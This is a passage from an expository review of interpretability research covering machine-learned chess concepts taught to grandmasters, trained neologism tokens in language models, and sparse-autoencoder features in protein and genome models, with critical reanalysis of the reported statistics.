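| (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |

The first vector passes and the second fails at k = 2. The first passes even though human games account for 36% of its squared length and AlphaZero's games don't account for all of it.

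The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 initial candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

Novelty in this sense is measured only from the games played. Grandmasters may know an idea well but rarely play it, because they think it is bad or because opponents avoid the positions where it works. The comparison may also be biased, since Schut and colleagues derived the concept vectors from AlphaZero's own play, and any such vector might fit AlphaZero's games slightly better than human games. They chose this measure because the alternative was to judge novelty from a description of the concept, which their method doesn't produce. The measure is better than having no test of novelty, as is normal in work on SAEs, but a high score can't establish that no human has had the idea.

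### What four grandmasters learned

The four participants had all held world championship titles. Each solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
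|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The journal version reports the fourth gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16 (44%). It also reports that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that total counts the first set twice, and each score is based on only 12 to 16 puzzles.

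One grandmaster seems to have learned a concept on whose puzzles the grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. One of these puzzles comes from the opening. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This loses three points of material by the usual count, but White stands better because the pawn's advance to h6 has weakened Black's king. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

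In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. This could describe much of good chess, and they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples share. The concept still lacks a description that could be used to predict new instances.

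The 2023 preprint also presents a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, illustrated by puzzles involving the pawn advances g4 and a4. Across the 13 concepts in the study, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. A failure is hard to interpret with four puzzles before the lesson and four after it. People may be unable to learn the concept, the lesson may have been too short, or the vector may not represent one coherent idea.

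Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. That is encouraging, but the evidence that they learned these particular concepts is weak. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Because gains come in whole puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32 if scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

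The grandmasters solved different puzzles before and after studying the concepts. Random assignment balances difficulty on average, but one set of four puzzles can easily be harder than another. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so no result was replicated in a second participant.

The lack of a comparison group is more serious. Neither version of the paper describes a control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, although the experiment with student networks included this control. Someone who has just missed 12 puzzles out of 12 has learned that the natural move is usually wrong, and might do better next time just by rejecting it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the participants to look for counterintuitive moves. They think this matters less for players who routinely search for such moves, which is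 plausible but untested.

The marking has a similar ambiguity. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, so a grandmaster who found a different good move got no credit. The right move with the wrong reasoning also counted as wrong, which guards against lucky guesses but makes the score partly a matter of judgement.

A more direct test would be whether people can recognise the concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring a person's grasp of a machine concept by how well they predict its value on new examples, using a superhuman chess concept as an illustration. The model could write quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding. In a version for AlphaZero, the grandmaster would try to pick out prototypes of a concept from a set that also included other difficult positions. Being primed to look for strange moves would not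 help much, since every position would have one.

### Will machine concepts converge with human ones?

Teaching people machines' concepts will be only a temporary need if machines and people eventually arrive at the same ones. Two hypotheses support the idea that they will. The alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world lends itself to certain summaries, so very different learners will tend to find the same ones. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, they represent reality more and more similarly, even when they are trained on different kinds of data.

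Chess provides some of the best evidence for convergence. McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in AlphaZero, which could not have copied them from people, so the concepts presumably arise from the game itself.

Hewitt and colleagues reply in their position paper on vocabulary that some differences will remain. People cannot reason about the tiny changes that make up adversarial examples, and nobody can yet explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes changes the answer completely.

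Superhuman skill may not require new concepts, which weakens the argument that superhuman machines will widen the gap between human and machine concepts. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of such skill: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Only the last clearly requires a new concept. The queen sacrifice depends on what happens many moves after the bishop goes to g5, and a player could miss it by not calculating far enough. Improvement on unseen puzzles is some evidence that more than calculation is involved, which is another reason to include a comparison group.

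Both hypotheses also leave room for features that match no human concept, which weakens them as objections. Different networks could learn the same features as one another without learning the concepts people use. And even if networks and people would eventually find the same concepts, people may not have found them all yet. Entropy was as natural a summary of a gas in 1800 as it is today, but Rudolf Clausius did not name it until 1865. A network that learned entropy in 1800 would have had a feature that matched no human concept, which is consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis.

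*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the claim that people and machines learn the same concepts from the claim that people can understand a machine's concepts when given the right explanation, even if they would not have formed those concepts on their own. The first claim implies the second, but the second could be true without the first. McGrath and colleagues' results bear on the first claim, and the grandmaster study bears on the second. The grandmaster study is a favourable test because the concepts had already been taught successfully to a network and the grandmasters were among the strongest players alive. According to the 2025 paper, people should understand a good explanation given enough time and memory, but the grandmasters had only a fixed amount of time.

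### Adding a word to a frozen model

Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach concepts without putting them into words. But a player who learns a concept this way still has no short name to use for it with other people. In their journal article, Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should routinely coin such terms.

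According to Hewitt and colleagues, a successful word has a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" covers so much that it conveys little. A successful word also combines with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it, so people can use a new word to discuss a concept while they are still learning what the word means.

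They also propose a way to give a language model such a word, or neologism. A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the tokens of a prompt into embeddings before the first layer. Researchers add one new token and train only its embedding. The rest of the model stays frozen, so its behaviour is unchanged whenever the new word is absent.

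Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. The training has four steps:

1. Copy the starting embedding from an existing word that has nothing to do with the concept, such as "accurate" or "single".
2. Take ordinary questions and add a request that contains the new word, in the form "Give me a … answer".
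3. Pair each question with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer in the model's usual style.
4. Adjust the embedding so that the chosen answers become more likely.

The training data for each word consist of 700 questions, each with three answers. The data contain no definition, so the word's meaning comes entirely from the examples.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method with another model, Mistral 7B. The loss that they minimised can be written as

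loss = −log σ(β(Δc − Δr)) − log σ(βΔc)

where Δc is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, Δr is the same for the rejected answer, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β is 0.2. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 2 ln 2, or 1.39. If training raises the chosen answer by 20 and lowers the rejected one by 5, the loss falls to about 0.02. If training leaves the chosen answer alone and lowers the rejected one by 25, the left-hand term is equally small but the total is still 0.70. The right-hand term therefore stops the embedding from succeeding just by making the usual answer unlikely.

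Most of these words express a human concept, such as brevity or flattery, for a machine to follow. One experiment in the position paper instead created a word that humans could use for a concept of the model's own, "good" by Gemma's own scoring. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected training examples. Asking for an "extremely good" answer in this sense produced answers that Gemma scored at 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". When asked for a "not good" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to help, and refusals were often the answers that it scored lowest.

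So the word did reveal something about Gemma's standards. The finding is small, and a person could have made it by reading the low-scoring answers. But the same method needs only two sets of examples and no description of how they differ, which is all a researcher has when a feature matches no human concept.

### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the new words meant, and they call its answers self-verbalizations. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma described responses with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". This is surprising because Gemma had been trained only to give such answers, not on descriptions of them.

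A fluent description can still be wrong. To test it, Hewitt and colleagues replace the new word in the prompt with the description and check whether the model behaves the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation, and score it by how much of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples it closes:

gap closed = (score with the description − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

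The best-known case began with an informal experiment. Researchers had trained a word to make Gemma give single-sentence answers, and they asked the model for ten synonyms. One was "lack". When they used the request "Give me a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers dropped from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu consisted mainly of the words "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." In a larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4.

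Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. Later tests covered seven concepts and used both single synonyms and longer descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions.

| Concept behind the new word | New word | Longer description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
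| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

In the "lack" result, the model links a familiar concept, a short answer, to a word that people don't use for it. This shows that a word can mean something different to a model than it does to people, but not that the model has a concept people don't have.

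Even this link needs a control, because any strange request might shorten an answer. The other synonyms for the single-sentence word provide a partial one. "Record" had no effect, so not every odd noun shortens answers. But "text" closed 60% of the gap, nearly as much as "lack", and it has no obvious connection with brevity either. The effect also appeared in Gemini, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one model, though Google developed both models and they may have learned from similar data.

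Some of the strange synonyms may also be left over from the starting embedding. The word for short text started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms seem to describe the starting word more than the meaning learned in training. A researcher could check this by training the same word from several starting embeddings and keeping only the synonyms that recur.

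The word for frequent use of "like" worked perfectly, but the longer description closed only 32% of the gap, even though any English speaker could describe the concept in a few words. A model can therefore follow a concept without describing it well. This makes a failed self-verbalization, like a low explanation score, poor evidence that no human concept matches.

### Do existing words suffice?

Another objection to neologisms is that people can describe a new idea with the words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are hard to use and to combine. For example, someone who had to explain what a house is each time would struggle to talk about houseboats.

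The experiments so far give this objection considerable support. In the table, the longer descriptions did at least as well as the new word for four of the seven concepts. Park and colleagues compared a new word with the plain-English instruction used to generate its training examples. For answers under 50 words, the word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to young schoolchildren, the instruction did clearly better, with 85.7% against the word's 69.2%. The method's main promise is that words combine, but the child-friendly effect fell to 23.4% when they used both new words in one request.

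In all these tests, someone wrote down the concept in English before generating examples of it, so we should expect English to be adequate for expressing it. The position paper reports a partial exception, in which English expressed a request clearly but did not control the model. Gemma did not follow plain requests for long answers of a specified length, but met them much more often after training on a replacement for the word "ensure".

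Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues came closer to the hard case with a word for answers that Gemini would consider more probable than a reference answer. This definition is easy to state, but a person cannot tell which of two answers Gemini finds more probable by looking at them. Gemma met the criterion 67% of the time when prompted with the new word and 28% when prompted with five examples. For short answers, the examples worked better than a new word (92% against 74%). They also trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. When a request combined all three concepts, average success was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with the examples. The new word therefore helped most with the concept that people would find hardest to recognise, although this is one concept in one small model.

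Stronger models may be able to learn a new word from examples alone. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues put ten examples of a new word's meaning in the prompt, Gemini-2.5-Pro followed them quite well, but Gemma did much worse than it did with a trained embedding.

In all of these experiments, the model learned to read the new word but not to write it. Park and colleagues did not prevent Mistral from writing its new word. When they asked Mistral what the word for child-friendly answers meant, it sometimes produced non-words such as "Poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write the new word, which seems more likely than Mistral having coined names for new concepts.

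Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, directly train the model to write the new word. They add a second set of numbers for the new token so that the model can produce it, and they train with questions as well as requests. In some questions, the model names the behaviour in a passage or decides whether the passage contains it. In others, it compares two passages or picks the change that would remove the behaviour. They aimed to control harmful behaviour, and the words stood for familiar traits such as giving reckless advice about sports.

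Researchers could use the same questions to study an unmatched feature. They could train a word on texts that activate the feature, have the model judge new texts, and compare its answers with the feature's measured activity. If the two agreed, the researchers would have a word with a tested meaning and could then ask the model for descriptions. None of these studies has tried this with a feature that initially had no description. The explainers described earlier, which take a feature's direction as input in place of a word, come close, but they were trained on existing labels.

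### Placeholder names

Scientists often name things before they understand them. A protein domain is a section that recurs in many different proteins, and biologists can recognise one from its sequence without knowing what it does. Protein databases contain many families of such domains, each labelled DUF, for "domain of unknown function", followed by a number.

The name "domain of unknown function" (DUF) means only that a pattern recurs in proteins, which is close to the claim that a feature is real, and that its function is unknown. Biologists later found that DUF1 makes a small signalling molecule in bacteria and DUF2 breaks it down. The domains are now called GGDEF and EAL, after the one-letter codes of amino acids typical of their sequences.

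Hewitt and colleagues suggest writing the "sentiment" neuron's concept with a subscript M, for machine, to distinguish it from the human concept. The familiar word still gives a useful hint, but readers may forget the subscript and assume the human meaning. A numeric label avoids this confusion but doesn't help readers remember what the feature responds to.

A DUF (domain of unknown function) number is useful because anyone with a new protein can compare its sequence with the family's pattern to find out whether it contains the domain. The index of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature identifies it only within its own dictionary, and a dictionary trained from another seed may not contain the feature at all. A name usable across dictionaries would need to come with the model and layer, the direction, a threshold for counting the feature as active, and examples on both sides of that threshold.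 Other researchers could then check whether their own dictionaries contain the feature, and two groups could notice if they had named the same pattern differently.

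## Features in protein and genome models

Biologists know about some gaps in their databases, such as domains of unknown function, but other gaps are harder to see. When a feature of a protein model is active where a database has no label, the feature may be wrong, the label may be missing, or the feature may track something nobody has described. Biology is a good field for studying this problem because experiments can often distinguish between these explanations. For example, a researcher can change one amino acid and measure whether the protein still works.

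Reading examples helps less than it does with text, because nobody reads protein sequences or DNA fluently. Researchers therefore depend on databases such as Swiss-Prot, whose protein entries curators have reviewed by hand. These databases are especially incomplete for short functional patterns, called motifs. ELM, the main database of motifs in plants, animals and fungi, had only about 350 in 2025 (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025, *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*). Most studies start from a database, but Jedryszek and Crook first tested features in Boltz-1 without labels.

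### How many protein features match an annotation

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a language model that learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence. This version has six layers, and each represents an amino acid as 320 numbers. They trained a dictionary of 10,240 features for each layer and compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, including binding sites, motifs and domains.

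Ordinary F1 is too harsh for this comparison because many features are far more specific than the labels. Feature f/7653 is active on two positions in the domain of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. It never made a mistake on the test proteins, but the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision per amino acid and changed recall to

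recall = (labelled domains with at least one correct activation) / (all labelled domains)

The feature was active in every such domain, so its recall and F1 rose to 1. The correction is sensible, but it makes a match less informative. The label "tyrosine recombinase domain" doesn't explain why the feature picks out those two positions. A label can also be too narrow. Three features got the same label, for the barrel-shaped part of one family of bacterial membrane proteins, but only one was specific to that family (F1 of 0.998). The other two responded to such barrels more generally (0.793 and 0.611).

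With a cut-off of 0.5, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched some concept, which is 25% of the dictionary. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309.) Across the layers, less than 20% of features had a Swiss-Prot label. Simon and Zou contrast the 2,548 features with at most 46 matching neurons per layer, but a layer has only 320 neurons, so 46 is 14% of them. The range of concepts is better evidence for the dictionary, because its features covered 143 concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons.

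When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new dictionaries, no feature matched a biological concept, though hundreds matched individual amino acids. Matching features against databases therefore distinguished trained networks from random ones much better than explanation scores did in Heap and colleagues' study, probably because recognising a binding site requires context.

*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that also predicts protein structures, reports a similar contrast with a much longer list of 9,276 concepts. Labels fitted 13.7% of live features, compared with 1.1% for an untrained control. Most of the labelled features detected a protein family or domain from a few amino acids in each member. When the researchers replaced the model's stored information about 300 proteins with the SAE's reconstruction, the F1 score of its answers about function fell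 only from 0.781 to 0.774. The SAE's features therefore retain most of the information the answers depend on, but the test doesn't measure how much of it is in the 86% of features without a label.

### Grouping and describing the rest

Simon and Zou also tried to interpret features they could not label using Swiss-Prot. They grouped features with similar decoder directions and found that one group without any Swiss-Prot match responded to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Grouping can help because a feature that is puzzling alone may have neighbours that are easier to interpret.

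They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, Claude saw proteins that activated it to different degrees, with their database entries. Claude then used its description to predict the feature's maximum activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, and a feature's correlation depended very little on how well it matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

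The test is easier than it sounds because Claude could see the new proteins' database entries and had to predict only one number per protein. A description that named the right family could do well without identifying which amino acids activate the feature. Knowing a protein's family was not much help with feature f/8386, which detects a repeating helical structure that Swiss-Prot does not annotate and that occurs in proteins with many different functions. Claude therefore predicted this feature's strength less well, although it described the feature correctly.

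*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for ESMC, a newer and much larger model. GPT-5 agents had described every feature, and eleven categories of known biology, such as ligand-binding sites and structural motifs, account for 16,113 of them. It would be surprising if so few features fell outside familiar categories, so the agents probably gave each one the nearest familiar description, as explainers for language models do. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* explores labeling features by the local shape of the protein around each amino acid, which can be computed without a curator.

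### Features that found missing labels

Simon and Zou give three examples in which a feature's apparent errors pointed to gaps in Swiss-Prot. Feature f/939 is active on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a large group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. InterPro, a database that combines several others, listed a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. They also used feature f/436 to find a missing label for peptidase S1, a domain of protein-cutting enzymes, and InterPro confirmed it. InterPro confirmed only that each protein contained the motif or domain, not that the feature had located it correctly.

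The third example, f/9046, is less certain. It is active next to where certain glycosyltransferases bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Only one of the proteins had labels for these binding sites, so Simon and Zou used the feature to propose sites in the others. They say these proposals still need validation.

The two confirmed labels were missing from Swiss-Prot, but they were not new to biology because another database already had them. A review of *InterPLM* on the website PREreview raised two questions: whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would also have found the Nudix label, and whether the label was already in TrEMBL, Swiss-Prot's automatically annotated counterpart. If BLAST finds the same label, the feature is still real but adds nothing useful in this case.

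Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) automated the search in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. They matched features against more than 20 sources of annotation, then checked whether the parts of different proteins that activated a feature had similar three-dimensional structures. This produced at least 491 missing labels from CATH, a classification of protein shapes. They also found 615 features, 6% of the dictionary, that consistently activated on similar structures in unannotated proteins from environmental samples.

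Comparing structures is a better check than consulting a second database because it works even if nobody has labelled the protein. It can show quite directly that a label for a shape is missing, but is weaker evidence about function, since proteins with similar shapes can do different things.

### Features that predict where a protein goes

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used a larger ESM-2, with 650 million parameters, and dictionaries that mostly had 4,096 features. They built a viewer called InterProt. They sorted features in two ways instead of reporting the share that match Swiss-Prot. One was by the pattern of activity along the sequence: on single amino acids, at regular intervals, over stretches of various lengths, or over nearly the whole protein. This needs no biological labels, so it also works for unmatched features.

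The other way of classifying features was by protein family. The researchers took the protein that activated a feature most strongly, looked up its InterPro family, and called the feature family-specific if its activity predicted membership of that family with an F1 above 0.7. Many features met this threshold. Others were more specific than the usual terms. For instance, instead of one feature for helices, there were separate features for the start of a helix, helices buried inside the protein, and helices above a certain length.

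Adams and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features to predict properties of proteins, rather than looking for missing labels, and examined the features with the largest weights. A classifier for where proteins end up in the cell relied on a feature for a known signal that sends proteins to the nucleus. The signal consists of two clusters of positively charged amino acids joined by a linker of variable length. Adams and colleagues argue that if biologists had not known about the signal, this result would have given them a strong hypothesis. That seems right, though the important feature is easier to recognise when one already knows the answer.

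Some of the predictive features were harder to understand. Feature L28/3154 helps predict that a protein belongs in the cell membrane, and it is active mainly on runs of the amino acid alanine. This pattern is easy to describe, but its connection with the membrane is unclear. In another task, predicting whether hamster cells can produce a human protein, the feature that most strongly predicted success was active on a motif that Adams and colleagues could not identify.

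They suggest that such features could reflect biases in the data, flaws in the SAE or ESM-2, or undiscovered biological mechanisms. The alanine feature may have a fairly ordinary explanation, since alanine readily forms helices and most segments that cross a membrane are helices. A large weight in a classifier shows only that a feature is useful for prediction.

### Evo 2's prophage feature

The same problem arises in genome models. Evo 2 (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026) was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Researchers at Goodfire trained a dictionary on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of inputs, so some positions can have more active features than others. They chose layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically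 interesting at first inspection, according to Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*. This is a reasonable way to start, but it favours layers with features that biologists can recognise.

The best-known feature, f/19746, responds to prophages. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, and a prophage is phage DNA that has become part of a bacterium's genome. The researchers found the feature by looking for those most active in labelled regions, so it matched a known concept from the start. Its behavior outside those regions is more interesting.

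The feature was also active in CRISPR arrays, where bacteria store short pieces of DNA, called spacers, from phages that infected their ancestors. It stayed active when the researchers scrambled the spacers, so they concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and had not simply memorised phage sequences. The result also counts against the description "DNA that came from phages", which fits intact spacers but not scrambled ones. The feature may be responding partly to the layout of the array.

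The feature was active in some regions that geNomad, a standard tool for finding phages, had not marked. These regions contained genes typical of prophages, such as integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. They may be prophages that geNomad missed, but other kinds of mobile DNA carry integrases too.

#### The LAMBDA benchmark

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It scored the feature with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes into account true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives.

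MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

An MCC of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every prediction is wrong. The measure suits prophages because they take up little of a genome. Suppose a genome has 1,000 segments, 50 of them in prophages. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 95% of segments, but its MCC would count as 0. A detector that flagged 50 segments, 35 of them correctly, would have an MCC of

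(35 × 935 − 15 × 15) / √(50 × 50 × 950 × 950) ≈ 0.68

With 33 correct instead of 35, the MCC would be about 0.64.

A single feature, f/19746, performed almost as well as a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations for labelled phage and bacterial DNA. After the same smoothing and filtering, the feature had a mean MCC of 0.636 and the classifier 0.680. The best traditional tool, geNomad, scored about 0.11 higher than the classifier. In some genomes the feature was active almost only in prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places, so a biologist using it on a new species would not know which to expect.

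Lindsey and colleagues also give a rare estimate of how often apparent errors are due to missing labels. Scans with various genome models flagged 305 regions that did not overlap any prophage in the reference data, and the team reviewed the genes in each one.

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Genomic island, or a mobile element that may be one | 47 |
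| Unlikely phage | 31 |

Only 7% were likely phages. One of the clearest, in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*, had genes for a phage's head and tail and for breaking open its host. So the reference data are incomplete, but most of the apparent errors were not clear prophages. This result balances the Nudix example, which Simon and Zou selected because it worked. The 22 regions cannot be credited to f/19746, because the scans used many models.

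Lindsey and colleagues think most of the regions are real mobile DNA that resembles prophages. If so, the models may be detecting a broader category than prophages, such as DNA that arrived from elsewhere. Biologists already have terms for such DNA, and comparing the feature's activity with labels for several kinds of mobile DNA would test this explanation.

A feature can match a biological category almost perfectly and still be of little use for a task. In *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*, Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck (2026) trained a smaller dictionary on the same layer of Evo 2. One feature responded to deletions of Alu elements, sequences of about 300 letters that recur throughout the human genome. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped an Alu annotation. They wanted to filter out false reports of large insertions and deletions.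 Their best classifier on SAE features had an F1 of 92.4%, compared with 95.7% for a simple classifier that used 15 standard measurements and 93.8% for keeping every report.

### Motifs without names

Researchers who study gene regulation have dealt with unnamed patterns for longer. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off by binding to short DNA motifs. BPNet, a neural network that predates current work on SAEs, predicts where these proteins bind in a DNA sequence, down to the individual letter. In its original application in 2021, it learned a pattern in which the protein Nanog tends to bind at sites spaced in step with the turns of the DNA helix. Its developers also used CRISPR gene editing to change individual letters and test how binding sites affect one another.

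*Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* uses the field's usual way of extracting motifs from such a network:

1. A method called DeepSHAP estimates how much each DNA letter contributed to a prediction.
2. TF-MoDISco collects the stretches with large contributions and groups those that look alike.
3. Each group becomes a matrix that gives, for every position, how common or how important each letter is.

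A matrix of letter frequencies can score any new sequence s. If all four letters are equally common in the background, the score is

score(s) = Σ log₂[pᵢ(sᵢ) / 0.25]

where pᵢ(sᵢ) is how often the letter at position i of the sequence appears there in the motif. A letter that appears half the time adds 1, and one that appears an eighth of the time subtracts 1.

Researchers compare the matrix with databases of known motifs, and a match suggests which protein binds there. A motif without a match is still described precisely enough to search for in other DNA. In the same study, researchers also trained one network on data about where proteins bind and another on data about which DNA is accessible to them. They used the same 154,827 regions for both and compared the motifs. A motif that appears in both is unlikely to be an artifact of one experimental method.

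#### Testing an arrangement of binding sites

*Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* tested a learned pattern in living animals. The model, BPNet, had identified a "Tead double" motif, a pair of binding sites where the protein TEAD4 binds cooperatively. The researchers chose an enhancer (a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity) with a single Tead site. Guided by BPNet's predictions, they used CRISPR to replace the single site with a double one in mouse stem cells, then put the cells into embryos. The target gene's activity increased, as predicted.

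This result is much stronger evidence than a correlation, partly because the edit was meant to increase activity. Many changes would break an enhancer, but few would make it work better. The embryo test covers only one enhancer. The new motif was also a strong binding site, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the arrangement. The claim that the pattern matters across the genome rests on binding data.

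#### Matrices for SAE features

Hou and colleagues applied a similar description to SAE features. Their method, MotifAE, adds a term to the loss that encourages a feature to have similar strengths at nearby amino acids. They trained a dictionary of 40,960 features on ESM-2, of which 6,421 were active on coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids. For each of these features, they aligned the stretches and built a matrix. Some of the patterns are easy to state, such as "LPLP", which alternates leucine and proline.

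Only 146 features matched a known motif in the ELM database under the strictest test. Some features were less specific than the motif labels they matched. Feature f27416 matched 17 different motifs, all at the very end of a protein, and "a functional ending" describes it better than any of those 17 labels. It was active in 96% of proteins known to have a functional motif there, but in only 39% of random proteins.

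Most of the other features have a matrix but no known function. The matrix may also be an incomplete description, because a feature can depend on context that a five-letter pattern leaves out.

### Laboratory evidence for SAE features

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare SAE features with laboratory measurements, usually taken from earlier experiments. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses data from deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make many single changes to a protein and measure how well each version works. The protein lost more function when a change silenced a feature at more positions. This supports the claim that the features are real and useful, but it doesn't show that they are new, because they already matched known annotations.

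Hou and colleagues selected 1,404 features using measurements of folding stability from 70% of 412 protein domains, then tested them on the rest. The median rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 without the selection. The gain on unseen domains is good evidence that the features as a group carry information about stability, but it can't confirm that any particular feature does.

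*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga, 2026) came closer to testing a new hypothesis. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments, and some withstand heat much better than others. Features that predicted a high melting temperature were active on amino acids already known to matter and on others whose role nobody had described. To check selected candidates, the researchers simulated gradually replacing one amino acid with another and calculated the change in folding energy. The results made the candidates more plausible, but the simulations started from predicted structures, and nobody made the altered nanobodies to measure their melting temperatures.

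*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that changing features while a model generated enzymes raised the enzymes' predicted activity. Predicted activity is weaker evidence than measured activity because errors in the scoring model may inflate the edited sequences' scores.

The table sorts the main cases by the four meanings of "unknown" introduced at the start. It leaves out the prophage and Alu features themselves, because both matched known concepts.

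| Pattern | What was unknown | Evidence | Direct laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine runs in membrane proteins | Familiar quantity in an unexpected role | Weight in a classifier | No |
| Candidate stabilising amino acids in nanobodies | Familiar quantity in an unexpected role | Simulation | No |
| Nudix and peptidase S1 labels | Missing annotation | A second database | No |
| Glycosyltransferase binding sites | Missing annotation | Comparison with one labelled protein | No |
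| 491 CATH labels | Missing annotation | Similar structures | No |
| 22 likely phages | Missing annotation | Review of their genes | No |
| Helices in particular contexts | New combination | Inspection of structures | No |
| Functional protein endings (f27416) | New combination | Known motifs | No |
| Tead double motif | New combination | Edited DNA in mouse embryos | Yes |
| Motif that predicts production in hamster cells | No description yet | Weight in a classifier | No |

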